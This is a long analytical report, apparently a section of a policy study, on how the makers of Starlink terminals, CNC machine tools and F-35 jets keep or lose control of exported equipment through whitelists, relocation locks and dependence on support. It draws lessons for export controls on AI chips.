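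SpaceX and the Ukrainian government responded with two controls. One was a speed limit. SpaceX's network disconnected any ordinary terminal moving faster than 90 kilometres per hour, as a terminal on an attack drone would. Ukrainian military drones could still fly faster because their terminals had access to Starshield, SpaceX's version of the service for governments.

The other control was a list of approved terminals, which the press calls a whitelist. Ukraine's cabinet created it by resolution, and the defence ministry runs it with SpaceX, according to the ministry's *Countering russian drones*. The Ukrainian side collects each terminal's identifying numbers and sends them to SpaceX in batches, and SpaceX's network refuses to serve any terminal in Ukraine that is not on the list. Soldiers register through the military's DELTA system, businesses through the government's Diia portal, and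 civilians in person at public service centres or post offices. The ministry does not let civilians register online, citing security reasons.

Previously, SpaceX could cut off a Russian terminal only after someone had worked out that it was Russian. Under the list, every terminal in the country was off unless somebody in Ukraine had vouched for it. That makes the list a permission lock, although it is in SpaceX's network rather than in the terminal.

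The ministry announced on February 1 that unverified terminals would lose service, and registration instructions followed the next day. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote the same day as the announcement that the company's steps against Russian use "have worked", presumably referring to the speed limit. Shortly before 3 a.m. on February 5 he reposted a registration guide, and Russian terminals began failing all along the front. Within four days of the announcement, SpaceX had cut off thousands of devices that it could not physically reach.

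Starlink verification also cut off some of the people it was meant to protect. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, acknowledged problems among soldiers who had not submitted their private terminals. A pro-Russian blogger claimed that both Ukrainian and Russian units were losing service. The ministry's *How to complete Starlink verification* shows the obstacles legitimate users faced. The first list covered only terminals submitted by the end of February 3, and anyone who applied later had to wait up to 48 hours. Russian strikes on the power grid had left most service centres running on backup power, and queues formed early in the morning. Nobody could check whether a particular terminal was on the list, and the ministry declined to explain how an owner could appeal.

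Nobody has published a count of the Ukrainian terminals that stopped working. The damage was limited because a terminal worked again once SpaceX added it to the list of registered terminals. Even so, a two-day wait is dangerous for a unit at the front, and an AI company would have little patience with a registration process that stopped its data centre for two days.

### What the cut-off did to Russian units

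Beskrestnov called the result a "catastrophe" for the enemy, and three Ukrainian commanders told the Kyiv Independent they had intercepted Russian complaints about mass failures. Officers closer to the fighting were more cautious. A deputy battalion commander of marines said assaults had slowed but not stopped. The chief of staff of Ukraine's Azov Corps saw no noticeable change, and a drone operator expected the benefit to last only a few weeks.

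Three days after the cut-off, a source on Ukraine's General Staff said that Russian attacks had fallen in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). The Warsaw think tank OSW (2026) found that the cut-off had contributed to worse Russian communications. Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainians, who had reason to present the measure as a success, but the Russian bloggers who complained in public had no such motive. Kolomychenko's assessment, which fits both accounts, is that communications became slower and coordination poorer, but that this was "not the collapse of command systems". Russian units still had military radios and fibre-optic cables laid behind the lines.

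Some Russian troops also turned to terminals from Gazprom Space Systems, an arm of Russia's state gas company. Its network has five satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and come back down. Most of the capacity already serves civilian customers in Russia. Euromaidan Press' *"It's ass": Ukraine's intelligence intercepts Russian troops struggling with Gazprom terminals* reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency released what it described as intercepted radio traffic, in which soldiers complained that the terminals were poor and that one could not carry video from drones.

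The more serious substitute is Rassvet, a Russian network of low-orbit satellites modelled on Starlink. Gutterman, in *Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground*, describes troubled satellites and a shortage of ground terminals that could leave Moscow waiting for years. But Flynn (2026) reported in *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia was already using Rassvet for military communications over Ukraine by November 2026. Both accounts can be true because an army can use a network for a few important links long before it can equip every unit.

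*For years Ukraine could jam or switch off Russia's battlefield comms* (Vivdych, 2026) argues that Rassvet may be the first Russian battlefield link that Ukraine cannot jam or switch off. Russia would probably have wanted such a network anyway, but losing Starlink gave it a strong reason to hurry. Chinese AI companies that expected a foreign government to switch off their chips would have a similar reason to buy from Huawei.

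### False registrations

Russian forces soon began trying to get terminals onto the list. By late February Kolomychenko was describing efforts to recruit Ukrainian citizens to activate smuggled terminals. The Ukrainian security service, the SBU, has since reported several such schemes:

- On July 24, 2026, it accused people in Kyiv of activating 76 terminals. Russia had recruited unemployed residents through the messaging app Telegram, according to Savić (2026), in *Ukraine's SBU Unveils Agents Who Illegally Activated 76 Starlink Terminals*.
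- A day later it announced the arrest of a man in Dnipro who had allegedly activated more than 1,000 by registering them at post offices with other people's details. The authorities blocked all of them, as Dubovyk (2026) reported in *Dnipro Suspect Arrested Over 1,000 Smuggled Starlink Terminals*.
- In November the Ukrainian news site Regionews.UA, in *Понад 160 Starlink для армії РФ*, reported that two people had registered more than 160 terminals for Russian handlers, some of them in the names of minors.

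These are accusations, and the SBU has an interest in showing that it catches spies. One case has firmer evidence that the terminals reached Russian troops. An agent in the frontline town of Izium registered 27 terminals, and one of them was later found with Russian soldiers in the occupied part of the Zaporizhzhia region, according to Ракурс's *Российский агент зарегистрировал для оккупантов 27 «Старлинков»*.

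The Russian army had only thousands of terminals before the cut-off, so with a thousand, one recruit may have restored a substantial part of what the army lost. The list had been in force for almost six months when the SBU announced his arrest, so some of the terminals could have worked for most of that time.

Officials would struggle to find false entries by checking the list alone. Ukraine's forces have acquired hundreds of thousands of terminals, so 200,000 is a cautious guess at the list's size. If 1,000 of those entries were false, they would make up 0.5% of the list, and an inspector who checked 100 entries at random would find no false ones about 60% of the time. A false entry would not look suspicious either, because it carries the name of a real person and the number of a real terminal. Officials have a better chance if they also look at how terminals are used, for example whether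 one that a civilian registered in Dnipro is working behind Russian lines.

Khimich thinks no such checking can fully solve the problem, because a service that civilians can buy freely cannot reliably exclude military abuse. He concludes that a government must either restrict civilian purchases or accept some abuse. Accepting some abuse seems reasonable in this case, because the list reduced Russian access and made it more expensive and dependent on recruits whom the SBU could arrest. SpaceX could also cut off each batch of false registrations as soon as somebody found it. Regulators of AI chips face the same choice between restricting sales and accepting some leakage, and should expect smugglers to target the registration office as well as the hardware.

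### Disputes over coverage

Ukraine's own access to Starlink has been in dispute since the first year of the war. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had told engineers in 2022 to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast while Ukrainian sea drones were approaching the Russian fleet. Musk replied that the area had never had coverage and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson then corrected his account. In 2025 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the order, that Musk had cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

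The effect on a drone crew without a link is the same whether the provider switched the service off or never switched it on. The distinction matters a great deal politically, because a company that declines a request can say it did nothing. Anyone who depends on a service is exposed to such refusals as well as to deliberate shutdowns.

SpaceX also limited the Ukrainian military's use of Starlink on drones and used geofencing to restrict where terminals worked, according to *Russian drones use Starlink*. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said his defence ministry had sought American approval, and more than $1 billion in funding, to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

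The speed limit of early 2026 did not affect Ukrainian military drones because they used Starshield, but in October 2026 Starshield became subject to a separate limit. On October 14 Ukraine's military command reported that drones on Starshield were losing their connections above 160 kilometres per hour. Meduza reported that the threshold fell to 60–80 kilometres per hour the next day and rose again the day after. However, a ministry source cited in a Reuters report in The Straits Times gave the limit on October 15 as 160, so the exact sequence is uncertain. The restrictions interfered with strikes on Russian forces and slowed the interceptor drones Ukraine uses against Russian attack drones. They ended on October 24, according to *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026).

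Nobody has established publicly who ordered the limits on Ukraine's use of Starshield. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). At the time, President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. A senior American official denied that the president had made any such request. Musk said that the US military or the president decides any limits on Starshield. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* reports, also from unnamed sources, that the decision was Musk's. The day after the restrictions ended, Carter's *Musk* (2026) in the Washington Examiner quoted him as saying that SpaceX had closed a "loophole" that allowed lethal Ukrainian drone strikes.

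Official inquiries have not settled the matter. The Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate and called it a contractual question, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). On November 13, a day after Ukraine reported new disruptions along the whole front, senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) wrote to Musk and told him to preserve his records. They noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had suggested SpaceX could impose limits on its own under its terms of service, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had also said the decision lay with the company.

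A speed threshold is subtler than a shutdown. It left Ukraine's command posts connected, because they do not move, but made fast drones unreliable. A controller who can adjust a service this finely can apply pressure without the drawbacks of a complete cut-off, and can more easily deny that anything happened. The same would be true of a control that slowed AI chips instead of stopping them.

### Refusing a service and disabling a device

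SpaceX could disable the Russian terminals without changing anything inside them, because a terminal is useless without the network. It blocks them using its own equipment, which the Russian army does not hold and cannot take apart. Russian units could attack only the step where SpaceX decides who a terminal belongs to, so they recruited people to register terminals.

A harvester needs only fuel and a driver to cut wheat, so stopping it remotely requires a part inside the machine that can keep the engine from running. The thief has that part and can hire consultants to work on it for months. An AI chip is similar because it needs electricity, cooling and connections to other chips in the same building, none of which has to come from its maker. A smuggled chip can work for years without contacting Nvidia.

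Mistakes are also easier to correct with a list kept by the network operator than with a lock inside the device. When the SBU found the 1,000 false registrations, SpaceX could cancel them at once. If the consultants in Chechnya had removed the lock from a harvester, Agrotek could not have put it back. SpaceX also introduced its list years after it had sold many of the terminals. A lock inside a device must be installed before the sale or added later in an update that the holder accepts, and the holder of a smuggled device has good reason to refuse.

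Some AI computing works like Starlink. A cloud company that rents out chips in its own data centre can cut off a customer by closing their account, and the customer has no hardware to take apart. The main weakness is false registration, since a Chinese company can rent through a front in another country. Closing accounts also does nothing about chips that smugglers have already delivered.

A chip that needed a new licence every month would depend on its seller somewhat as a terminal depends on SpaceX. But SpaceX checks its list on its own equipment, while the chip would have to check the licence itself, inside the buyer's building. A buyer who defeated that check could use the chip without the seller's licence.

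## Machine tools that stop working when moved

Some makers of machine tools, which cut or shape metal, already use relocation locks to enforce export rules. On the most advanced machine tools, a computer steers the cutting head through a programmed design, a method called computer numerical control (CNC). The same lathe can make parts for cars or missiles, so many governments require a licence to export it. To keep the machine with the licensed buyer, the lock deactivates it when someone moves it and keeps it off until the maker reactivates it. Relocation locks are the closest commercial control to those proposed for AI chips.

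### DMG Mori's procedure

The German-Japanese company DMG Mori is one of the world's largest makers of machine tools. According to DMG Mori's *Export Control*, its staff investigate each customer through documents and visits before a sale, apply to Japan's economy ministry for a licence, and check again before shipping. A committee of the whole board decides doubtful cases.

After the sale the company relies on a GPS-based device, which it says it fits to all its machines. A new machine does not run until DMG Mori has unlocked it, in three steps:

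1. Authorised export control staff register the position of the installation site and the name of the employee who will go there.
2. That employee visits the site and takes a second GPS reading.
3. The employee confirms that the two positions are identical, and the machine can then start.

If someone moves the machine without permission, it stays off. DMG Mori says the aim is to prevent military use by third parties who obtain a machine through an unauthorised sale or after the owner's bankruptcy.

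Moving the machine triggers this lock, so unlike the stop command used on the Melitopol harvesters, it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a theft in time. The maker then only has to refuse to reactivate the stopped machine, which is easier to do and to defend than shutting down a paying customer's working machine.

The visit is probably the strongest part of the procedure. A GPS reading shows where a machine is, while an employee on site can also see who is using it and what else is in the building. But the visit depends on a reliable employee, and DMG Mori has had trouble with its own staff in Russia. The company says it stopped doing business there in March 2022. DMG Mori (2024) says an internal investigation in autumn 2023 found that a few remaining employees in Moscow had sold 122 Russian-made machines without the knowledge of the responsible managers. The company identified three of the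 buyers, all civilian firms. Agentstvo's *One of the world's largest machine tool manufacturers* (2024) reports that documents obtained by the Russian news site cast doubt on the company's account of its withdrawal. It is unclear whether the 122 machines had relocation locks or who activated them.

A company can also lose control of its local staff to a foreign government. The German toolmaker Gühring announced in 2022 that it was leaving Russia, but it still owned its Moscow subsidiary two years later. According to C4ADS's *War Machine* (2024), Gühring said that the Russian government would not let it sell the subsidiary and that it no longer had any influence there. Meanwhile the subsidiary imported at least 979 shipments of Gühring products through a group of Turkish companies. Gühring makes cutting tools, which have no locks, but a machine maker in the same position would have to assume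 that someone else now controlled its "authorised employees" there.

### The machines in Russian arms plants

Russia's arms industry is a hard test for any such lock because it depends heavily on foreign machines. Before the war, Russia imported 70% to 90% of its CNC equipment, according to *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch. StateWatch also reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency has identified nearly 1,400 Western machines in more than 160 Russian weapons plants. DMG Mori made more of them than any other company.

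The count includes only machines that analysts could identify, largely from factory videos, leasing contracts and state procurement records, so the true number is higher. Moiseienko, in *How Russia Builds Its Deadliest Iskander Missiles Using Western Technology*, cites an estimate by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, another think tank, that Russia acquired more than 22,000 CNC machines between January 2023 and July 2024. China supplied 80–90% of Russia's CNC machine imports. If that share applies to the number of machines, between 2,200 and 4,400 came from other countries.

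Nobody has published how many of the 1,400 machines had a relocation lock, but many probably did not. In August 2024 DMG Mori said it was still "expanding the installation" of devices against unauthorised relocation, so some of its machines lacked them two and a half years after the invasion. Its undated export control page now says the devices are on "all machines", which may mean that it has since finished the work or fits them to every new machine. Other makers had no lock.

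Locks on every machine would have changed little for most of the 1,400, because StateWatch estimates that more than 80% probably reached the plants before February 2022, which leaves fewer than 280 that arrived later. The intelligence agency's record of one DMG Mori machining centre, which it links to cruise missile engines, is dated October 2020. Exporting such machines to Russia was generally legal then, and StateWatch says manufacturers often ignored the risk, assuming that the equipment would make car parts or household appliances. A relocation lock stops a machine only if it is moved, so it would not stop one that its maker installed at a Russian plant in 2019 and that stayed there after the law changed in 2022.

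AI chips could present the same problem. If the United States licenses the sale of H200 chips to a data centre in China, a relocation lock could keep them in that building, but it would do nothing if the operator began military work there or if the US government changed its mind about the sale.

Ukrainian intelligence seems to have seen this limit, because it has asked for more than a lock triggered by movement. When it launched a public database of the machines, it urged governments to make manufacturers fit GPS trackers and remote control systems, and urged manufacturers to shut down equipment after violations (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Ukraine launches portal "Tools of war in the weapon of the aggressor"*). Such a stop command could reach a machine that had never moved. In January 2026 the agency asked manufacturers to track their products continuously and warned that Russian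 arms companies often lease machines, which can hide the real user (UNITED24 Media, *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Foreign Machines Powering Russia's War Industry Despite Sanctions*). By October it was also recommending visits to the sites where machines are used and controls on spare parts, software updates and servicing (h.ua, *ГУР оприлюднило дані про 30 одиниць іноземного обладнання на російських заводах ракет*, 2026).

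The older machines have no stop command, so the main way to affect them is to let them wear out. Yurchenko (2026), in *Investigation*, used leaked documents to show how Galika-Service, part of a group built around a Swiss firm, has kept Western machines running in Russia since the invasion. Its contracts active between 2024 and late 2025 covered 87 Russian clients, 51 of them in the defence sector and the largest being the arms maker Kalashnikov. The contracts were worth nearly $3 million in total, which is very little for keeping that many factories supplied, though the documents cover only one service company.

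Russia also took over a DMG Mori factory in Ulyanovsk that made the machines. DMG Mori says it had shut the plant down to keep its technology out of the government's hands, but in February 2024 President Putin signed a decree transferring the plant to the state. It resumed production within months and, according to a local official, had hired 40 workers by that summer, with plans for 100. The plant has since exhibited copies of two DMG Mori models with a Russian control system, and DMG Mori's lock does not affect such copies.

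### What smugglers say about trackers

DMG Mori products continued to reach Russia after the company left. In *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped*, the independent Russian outlet IStories reports finding at least 6.4 billion rubles' worth of CNC machines and components in customs records for 2023, including 295 million rubles' worth of DMG Mori products. These figures don't show that anyone defeated a lock, because they include parts and may include machines that never had one.

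A June 2024 IStories investigation, summarised in Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian IT Sector Effectively Serves the Kremlin Despite Sanctions*, gives better evidence on the lock itself. A journalist posing as a customer contacted Dalkos, a Russian company that supplies foreign machines. An employee said Dalkos arranged a sale on paper to a company in a neighbouring country and sent the documents to the manufacturer, which did not always believe them. The employee said that if Dalkos learned a machine had location tracking, it told the Russian customer at the start that it could not deliver, because nobody would be able to activate the machine.

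Dalkos had revenue of about $50 million in 2023, and its clients made tanks, drones and air defence systems. Its website advertised DMG Mori among other brands. Even though its business depended on evading sanctions, the company saw a tracker as a reason to turn business away. This is the best public evidence that relocation locks work, although it comes from one salesman talking to a stranger.

The same investigation also found evidence that the trackers can be disabled. The Dalkos employee said that the company's richest clients had found specialists who could do it, and the journalist found another firm that offered to do it for 500,000 to 1 million rubles (about $5,600 to $11,200). The offer does not prove that the firm could do the work, or that the machine would run reliably afterwards.

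If the offer was genuine, the lock added little to the cost of a machine. The Economic Security Council counted 57 machines, made by foreign subsidiaries of European brands, that reached Russia between January 2023 and July 2024 at an average price of about $465,000. Disabling a tracker would have added 1% to 2% to that price, or 3% to 6% to the average price of all 22,000 machines, which was about $190,000.

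Dalkos turned down sales over an obstacle that cost little to remove, probably because a tracked machine put more than one sale at risk. Dalkos depended on foreign companies that posed as ordinary buyers, and it warned customers not to ask the manufacturer for help because that would expose them. A tracker that reported a Russian address would also expose them, and the manufacturer would then refuse the next order too. If that was the reason, much of the lock's value lay in the information it gave the manufacturer, and a control that only reported location might have kept much of that value without stopping any machine.

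Dalkos's paper sales also show that a lock gives no protection when the maker believes a false story about the buyer. According to Kamil Galeev, whose research group Rhodus studies Russian missile production, manufacturers often keep the activation key until a machine is installed, so the buyer has to contact them before starting it. A deceived maker will supply the key itself. DMG Mori's site visit guards against this, but checking documents alone does not.

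### The missing Tsugami lathes

The Japanese company Tsugami sold precision lathes without a lock to stop them working if they were moved. In 2025 Japan's economy ministry investigated the company after Ukraine warned that Russian forces were using Japanese machine tools. It found that more than 300 lathes had gone missing after Tsugami sold them to seven Chinese companies. Investigators had traced about 30 to Russia, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Japan finds Russian military got banned machine tools through Chinese companies*. Because nobody could disable the lathes remotely, the ministry ordered Tsugami to end its contracts with the intermediaries and to stop supporting the machines in Russia.

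The 300 were probably only part of the trade. StateWatch's *"Lost" Machines* (2025) found that Russian imports of Tsugami lathes and components rose from $2–3 million a year in 2020–2021 to more than $62 million in 2024. One Chinese supplier, Ele Technology, which registered as a company seven weeks after the invasion, shipped $49 million worth in less than ten months of 2024, until the United States sanctioned it. One Russian distributor, AMG, bought 88% of the total according to StateWatch, or 87% according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet.

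StateWatch's journalists then posed as managers at a Russian maker of radar components and tried to buy a lathe. A Chinese company replied that it was not allowed to supply Tsugami machines to Russia and asked about the buyer. It later offered lathes from Tsugami's Chinese subsidiary instead, without asking any questions.

A relocation lock would have made this trade harder, since each lathe would have stopped when it left its registered site in China. But Tsugami sells through distributors, and if a distributor's own staff registered the site and made the visit, the check would depend on people with a motive to lie. False registration similarly defeated part of the Starlink list. DMG Mori sends its own employee, which costs more and works only where the company has staff it can trust.

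More than 100,000 of Tsugami's lathes are in China. If owners moved 1% of them in a year (a modest, hypothetical figure), Tsugami would have to examine about 1,000 moves, more than three times the number of lathes the ministry found missing. Most of the moves would be innocent. Checking them all carefully would be expensive for a company of Tsugami's size, but approving them quickly would make smuggling easier.

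### Other companies' controllers

Many machines that reach Russia now combine a Chinese body with a Western or Japanese controller, the computer that steers the cutting head. Siemens of Germany and Fanuc of Japan, two of the few leading controller makers, can legally sell to Chinese machine builders, whose finished products count as Chinese and can go to Russia. In *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia*, Steblivskyi and Liemienov examined machines that a sanctioned Russian distributor sold under two obscure brand names, and matched them to two Chinese manufacturers and a Taiwanese one. Most of the machines had Fanuc controllers.

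Ukrainian intelligence listed another 30 foreign-made items at Russian arms plants in October 2026. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's missile makers use gear from seven countries*, reports that 17 came from outside China and that the Chinese machines used European, Japanese and Taiwanese parts.

A controller maker could in principle lock its product to a location, but it sells the controller before anyone knows where the finished machine will go, so it would have to depend on the Chinese builder to report the final site. Siemens told Steblivskyi and Liemienov that it had delivered no sanctioned goods to Russia and would investigate any sign of circumvention. It added that it could not always rule out goods reaching Russia without its knowledge.

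A lock is also useless if the company that controls it wants to make the sale. *German firm Priminer supplied CNC machines to Russian arms manufacturers despite sanctions* (The Insider, 2026) cites a report in the German newspaper Die Zeit that Priminer, a German-Chinese machine maker, kept supplying Russian defence companies after the invasion. Many of its machines had Siemens controllers. Priminer knew who its customers were, so a lock it controlled would not have stopped the sales.

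Russian companies are trying to do without foreign controllers. Documents obtained by Steblivskyi and Liemienov show that firms belonging to the air defence manufacturer Almaz-Antey are developing replacements for the Siemens controllers in machines they already own. This is possible because the controller is a separate unit, and the motors and frame will work with another one. A lock on an AI chip would be harder to replace, because the circuits that enforce it can be on the same piece of silicon as the circuits that do the arithmetic.

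### Owners who move their own machines

A relocation lock stops any machine that is moved, whatever the reason. *High precision machines cannot move without the permission of the manufacturer* (2017), a blog post that retells a discussion on a machinists' forum, describes a company that bought eight Mori milling machines and soon moved them to another of its plants, where none of them would run. The manufacturer reportedly told the owner that a new American law required the lock and that it would apply to all future top-class models.

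This account comes secondhand from an anonymous customer and doesn't name a law. DMG Mori's description doesn't mention a legal duty to fit the devices, and Ukrainian intelligence would have had little reason to ask governments to make trackers compulsory if they already were. If the story is true, the owner learned about the lock only after it had stopped eight machines. Such a mistake is easy to correct, because the owner knows at once that something is wrong and can ask the maker for a code. An owner whose maker has gone out of business, or has left the country as DMG Mori left Russia, would have nobody to ask for one.

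The lock also gives the maker power over the second-hand market. C4ADS found that brokers in third countries supply Russian customers with used machines from resellers. It quotes Nick Pinkston, a manufacturing entrepreneur, on how easily anyone can buy a used machine from a dealer or at auction. A relocation lock blocks much of this trade, because every resale to a new site needs the maker's consent. But used machines compete with the maker's new ones, so it could refuse consent, or charge for it, for reasons unrelated to exports. A lawful buyer couldn't easily tell whether a refusal or a fee was meant to control exports or to limit competition. Makers of AI chips would have the same conflict of interest, because two-year-old chips compete with new models.

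### A relocation lock on chips

A relocation lock modelled on DMG Mori's would hinder smuggling through a front company in a third country at two points. The front company would first have to install the chips at a real site and let someone from the maker visit. Once the chips reached China, someone would have to persuade the maker to reactivate them. Some of the servers in the Supermicro case allegedly moved on within weeks, too fast for a buyer who first had to set up a working data centre.

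The visits would cost much less per chip than per lathe. A workshop may have one or two Tsugami machines, while a single data centre can hold 10,000 AI chips worth several hundred million dollars, which one employee could inspect in a few days. The visitor would also need to check the chips' attestations to rule out replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case. GPS signals are weak indoors, and researchers have instead proposed estimating a chip's location from how long its replies take to arrive.

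A smuggler's specialists would also have more to gain from chips. If disabling the tracker on a machine tool costs around $10,000, a buyer with ten machines pays $100,000, because each machine needs its own visit and different models may need different work. A buyer with 10,000 identical chips could spread the cost of one method over all of them. At $10,000 a chip, the total would be $100 million, which might make smuggling unattractive, but at $100 a chip it would be $1 million and hardly matter. The price IStories found for machine tools is a poor guide to the price for chips, which would depend on whether the specialists had to repeat the work on every chip.

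## Exported weapons that depend on the seller's data, parts and service

A seller can disable an exported weapon by ending its support, without locking the weapon or sending it a command. Advanced weapons need spare parts, software updates, trained technicians and current information about the enemy, and many buyers can get these only from the country that sold the weapon. Without them, the weapon deteriorates over months or years. Like a permission lock, this method works by withholding something, but there is no code to enter and no set date on which the weapon stops working.

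The F-35, a stealth fighter made by the American company Lockheed Martin, is the most discussed example. Twenty countries have joined the programme, and in 2025 several of their governments had to answer questions about whether the United States could turn off their jets.

### The rumour of a hidden switch

In early March 2025 the Trump administration abruptly stopped sending military aid to Ukraine and sharing intelligence with it. News outlets in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain then raised the possibility that the F-35 had a kill switch. The idea predates these reports, and Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* traces it to an unsubstantiated rumour on social media.

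The first denials came from buyers. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said on March 5, "We have no indication that this is possible." Two days later the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics. Lockheed Martin pointed reporters to both statements. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that on March 18 the Pentagon office that runs the programme said, "There is no kill switch."

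The buyers' denials are weak evidence, because buyers could not easily find a switch if there were one. The aircraft runs on millions of lines of code, and American export rules keep many of its electronic units sealed. The Pentagon office is in a position to know, but it would have a strong reason to deny a switch that existed. Still, nobody has produced evidence of one. Two older stories of this kind are also weak evidence, because both are secondhand. Slashdot's *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons Against* repeats a report that Britain obtained codes from France to disable Argentina's Exocet missiles during the Falklands War of 1982. Modern Diplomacy's *The Programmable Diplomatic Kill Switch* (2017) mentions French processors that their maker could shut down remotely in exported military equipment.

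### What the aircraft openly depends on

*You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, published at the time by the defence news site TWZ, argues that the United States does not need a hidden switch because buyers depend on it in two publicly known ways.

One dependency is maintenance. Lockheed Martin and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, kept the rights to key technical data, so they largely control who may repair what. The sealed electronic units have to go back to designated facilities because nobody in the buyer's country knows how to repair them. Maintaining the stealth coating also takes special equipment. Spare parts are scarce even for the US military in peacetime, and smuggling or copying them would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, according to TWZ.

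F-35 buyers also depend on the United States for mission data files, which describe enemy radars and air defences. The aircraft uses them to identify threats and to plot the route on which it is hardest to detect. Ground crews load the files through a logistics network called ALIS, which the United States is replacing with ODIN. A US Air Force unit programs and tests the files for at least eleven other countries, which pay the whole cost. American policy forbids those countries to run independent tests outside the continental United States. The analyst Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, says Britain asked for its own laboratory and the United States finally refused in 2009.

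Without new files, the jet would still fly, but its information about the enemy would go out of date as the enemy moved or changed its radars. The jet would then be easier to detect and shoot down.

The Swiss ministry disputes part of this. In a statement reproduced in Lockheed Martin's *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*, it says that Switzerland needs nobody's consent to use its weapons in its own defence, and that the jet can fight effectively without a data link or satellite navigation. It concedes that Switzerland could be completely independent only if it developed the whole system itself. The ministry and TWZ are mostly describing different periods after an American cut-off. A Swiss pilot could take off the next day, but the fleet would be in a much worse state some time later. TWZ expects the decline "soon enough" but gives no figure.

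Some of this dependence comes from the terms of sale rather than from the engineering. Israel negotiated the right to operate its F-35s outside the ALIS and ODIN logistics systems, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad. The United States has also used its control of the F-35 programme against an ally. In 2019 it expelled Turkey for buying Russian S-400 air defence missiles and withheld jets that Turkey had already paid for.

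A hidden switch could ground a buyer's fleet in the middle of a war, without warning. Withholding data, parts and service takes longer to have an effect, and the buyer can anticipate it, stockpile parts and negotiate. But dependence is harder to defeat than a switch, because the buyer would have to replace an entire supply chain instead of breaking a lock.

### What five buyers decided

By late 2026, none of the governments discussed here had publicly cited a kill switch as a reason for deciding against the F-35, though some of their politicians had named dependence on the United States as a concern.

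Canada agreed in January 2023 to buy 88 F-35A jets. Prime Minister Mark Carney ordered a review of the purchase in March 2025, citing the "geopolitical environment". Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* notes that he did not mention a kill switch. *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets* (Buckby, 2026) reports that the review had no deadline and that Canada had committed to only 16 aircraft. *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the air force received its first two jets in October 2026, with the rest still under review.

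The Swedish company Saab has designed its rival offer to address Canada's worry about depending on the United States. It would assemble its Gripen E fighter in Canada with local firms (Pugliese 2026, *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab*). It also promises that critical information about the jet's operations and mission systems would stay under Canadian control (Ritchie 2026, *Saab says pilot training will take place in Canada if Ottawa buys*). Canada would still depend on the United States because the Gripen E has an American engine.

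**Portugal** has to replace its F-16s and had not ordered any F-35s. Its defence minister, Nuno Melo, came closest to giving dependence as a reason. He told the newspaper *Público* in March 2025 that an ally that had become less predictable might limit the use, maintenance or parts of the aircraft. In July 2026 he promised a decision soon and said the geopolitical context would count (ECO, *Ministro da Defesa promete substituição dos caças F-16 para “breve”*, 2026). By October he had put it off until 2027 (RTP, *PS questiona calendário da Lei de Programação Militar*, 2026). A former defence minister, João Gomes Cravinho, called buying the F-35 a serious mistake (Valduga, *Ex-ministro da Defesa de Portugal diz que comprar o F-35 seria um*, 2026). But in November the F-35 was still one of four candidates, alongside the Gripen E, the Eurofighter and the French Rafale (Cabrita-Mendes, *Caças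 suecos aceleram na corrida para substituir F-16*, 2026).

**Spain** is the only one of the five to have ruled out the F-35. It did so in August 2025, saying it would rely on the Eurofighter and later on the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a planned French, German and Spanish jet. *El País* said the aim was to put European industry first, according to Breaking Defense's *Spain rules out F-35 order, prioritizes Eurofighter and FCAS*. AFP's *Spain favours European options over US-made F-35 fighter jets* (2025) reports that relations with Washington were also bad because Spain had refused to raise defence spending to 5% of its economic output.

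The decision has left Spain short of combat aircraft. France and Germany abandoned FCAS in June 2026 (SpaceWar, *Spain says end of joint fighter jet project 'worrying for Europe'*). Spain is now extending the life of more than 60 American-made F-18s towards 2040, when they will be over fifty years old. Its navy will also lose its Harrier jump jets by 2032, and the F-35 was the only available aircraft that could replace them, according to InternetUA's *Іспанія відкладає виведення з експлуатації F-18 через нестачу бойових літаків* (2026).

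Switzerland cut its order from 36 F-35s to about 30 and gave price as the reason. The Swiss had understood the price to be fixed at about 6 billion francs. *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter* (Larson, 2026) reports that the United States asked for more, and that a parliamentary committee later found the price had never been fixed. Keeping all 36 jets would have cost another 1.1 billion francs. In September 2026, parliament approved an extra 394 million (La Télé, *Le Parlement approuve 394 millions supplémentaires pour les F-35*, 2026). Switzerland will therefore pay about 28% more per aircraft, based on the cost of the whole package.

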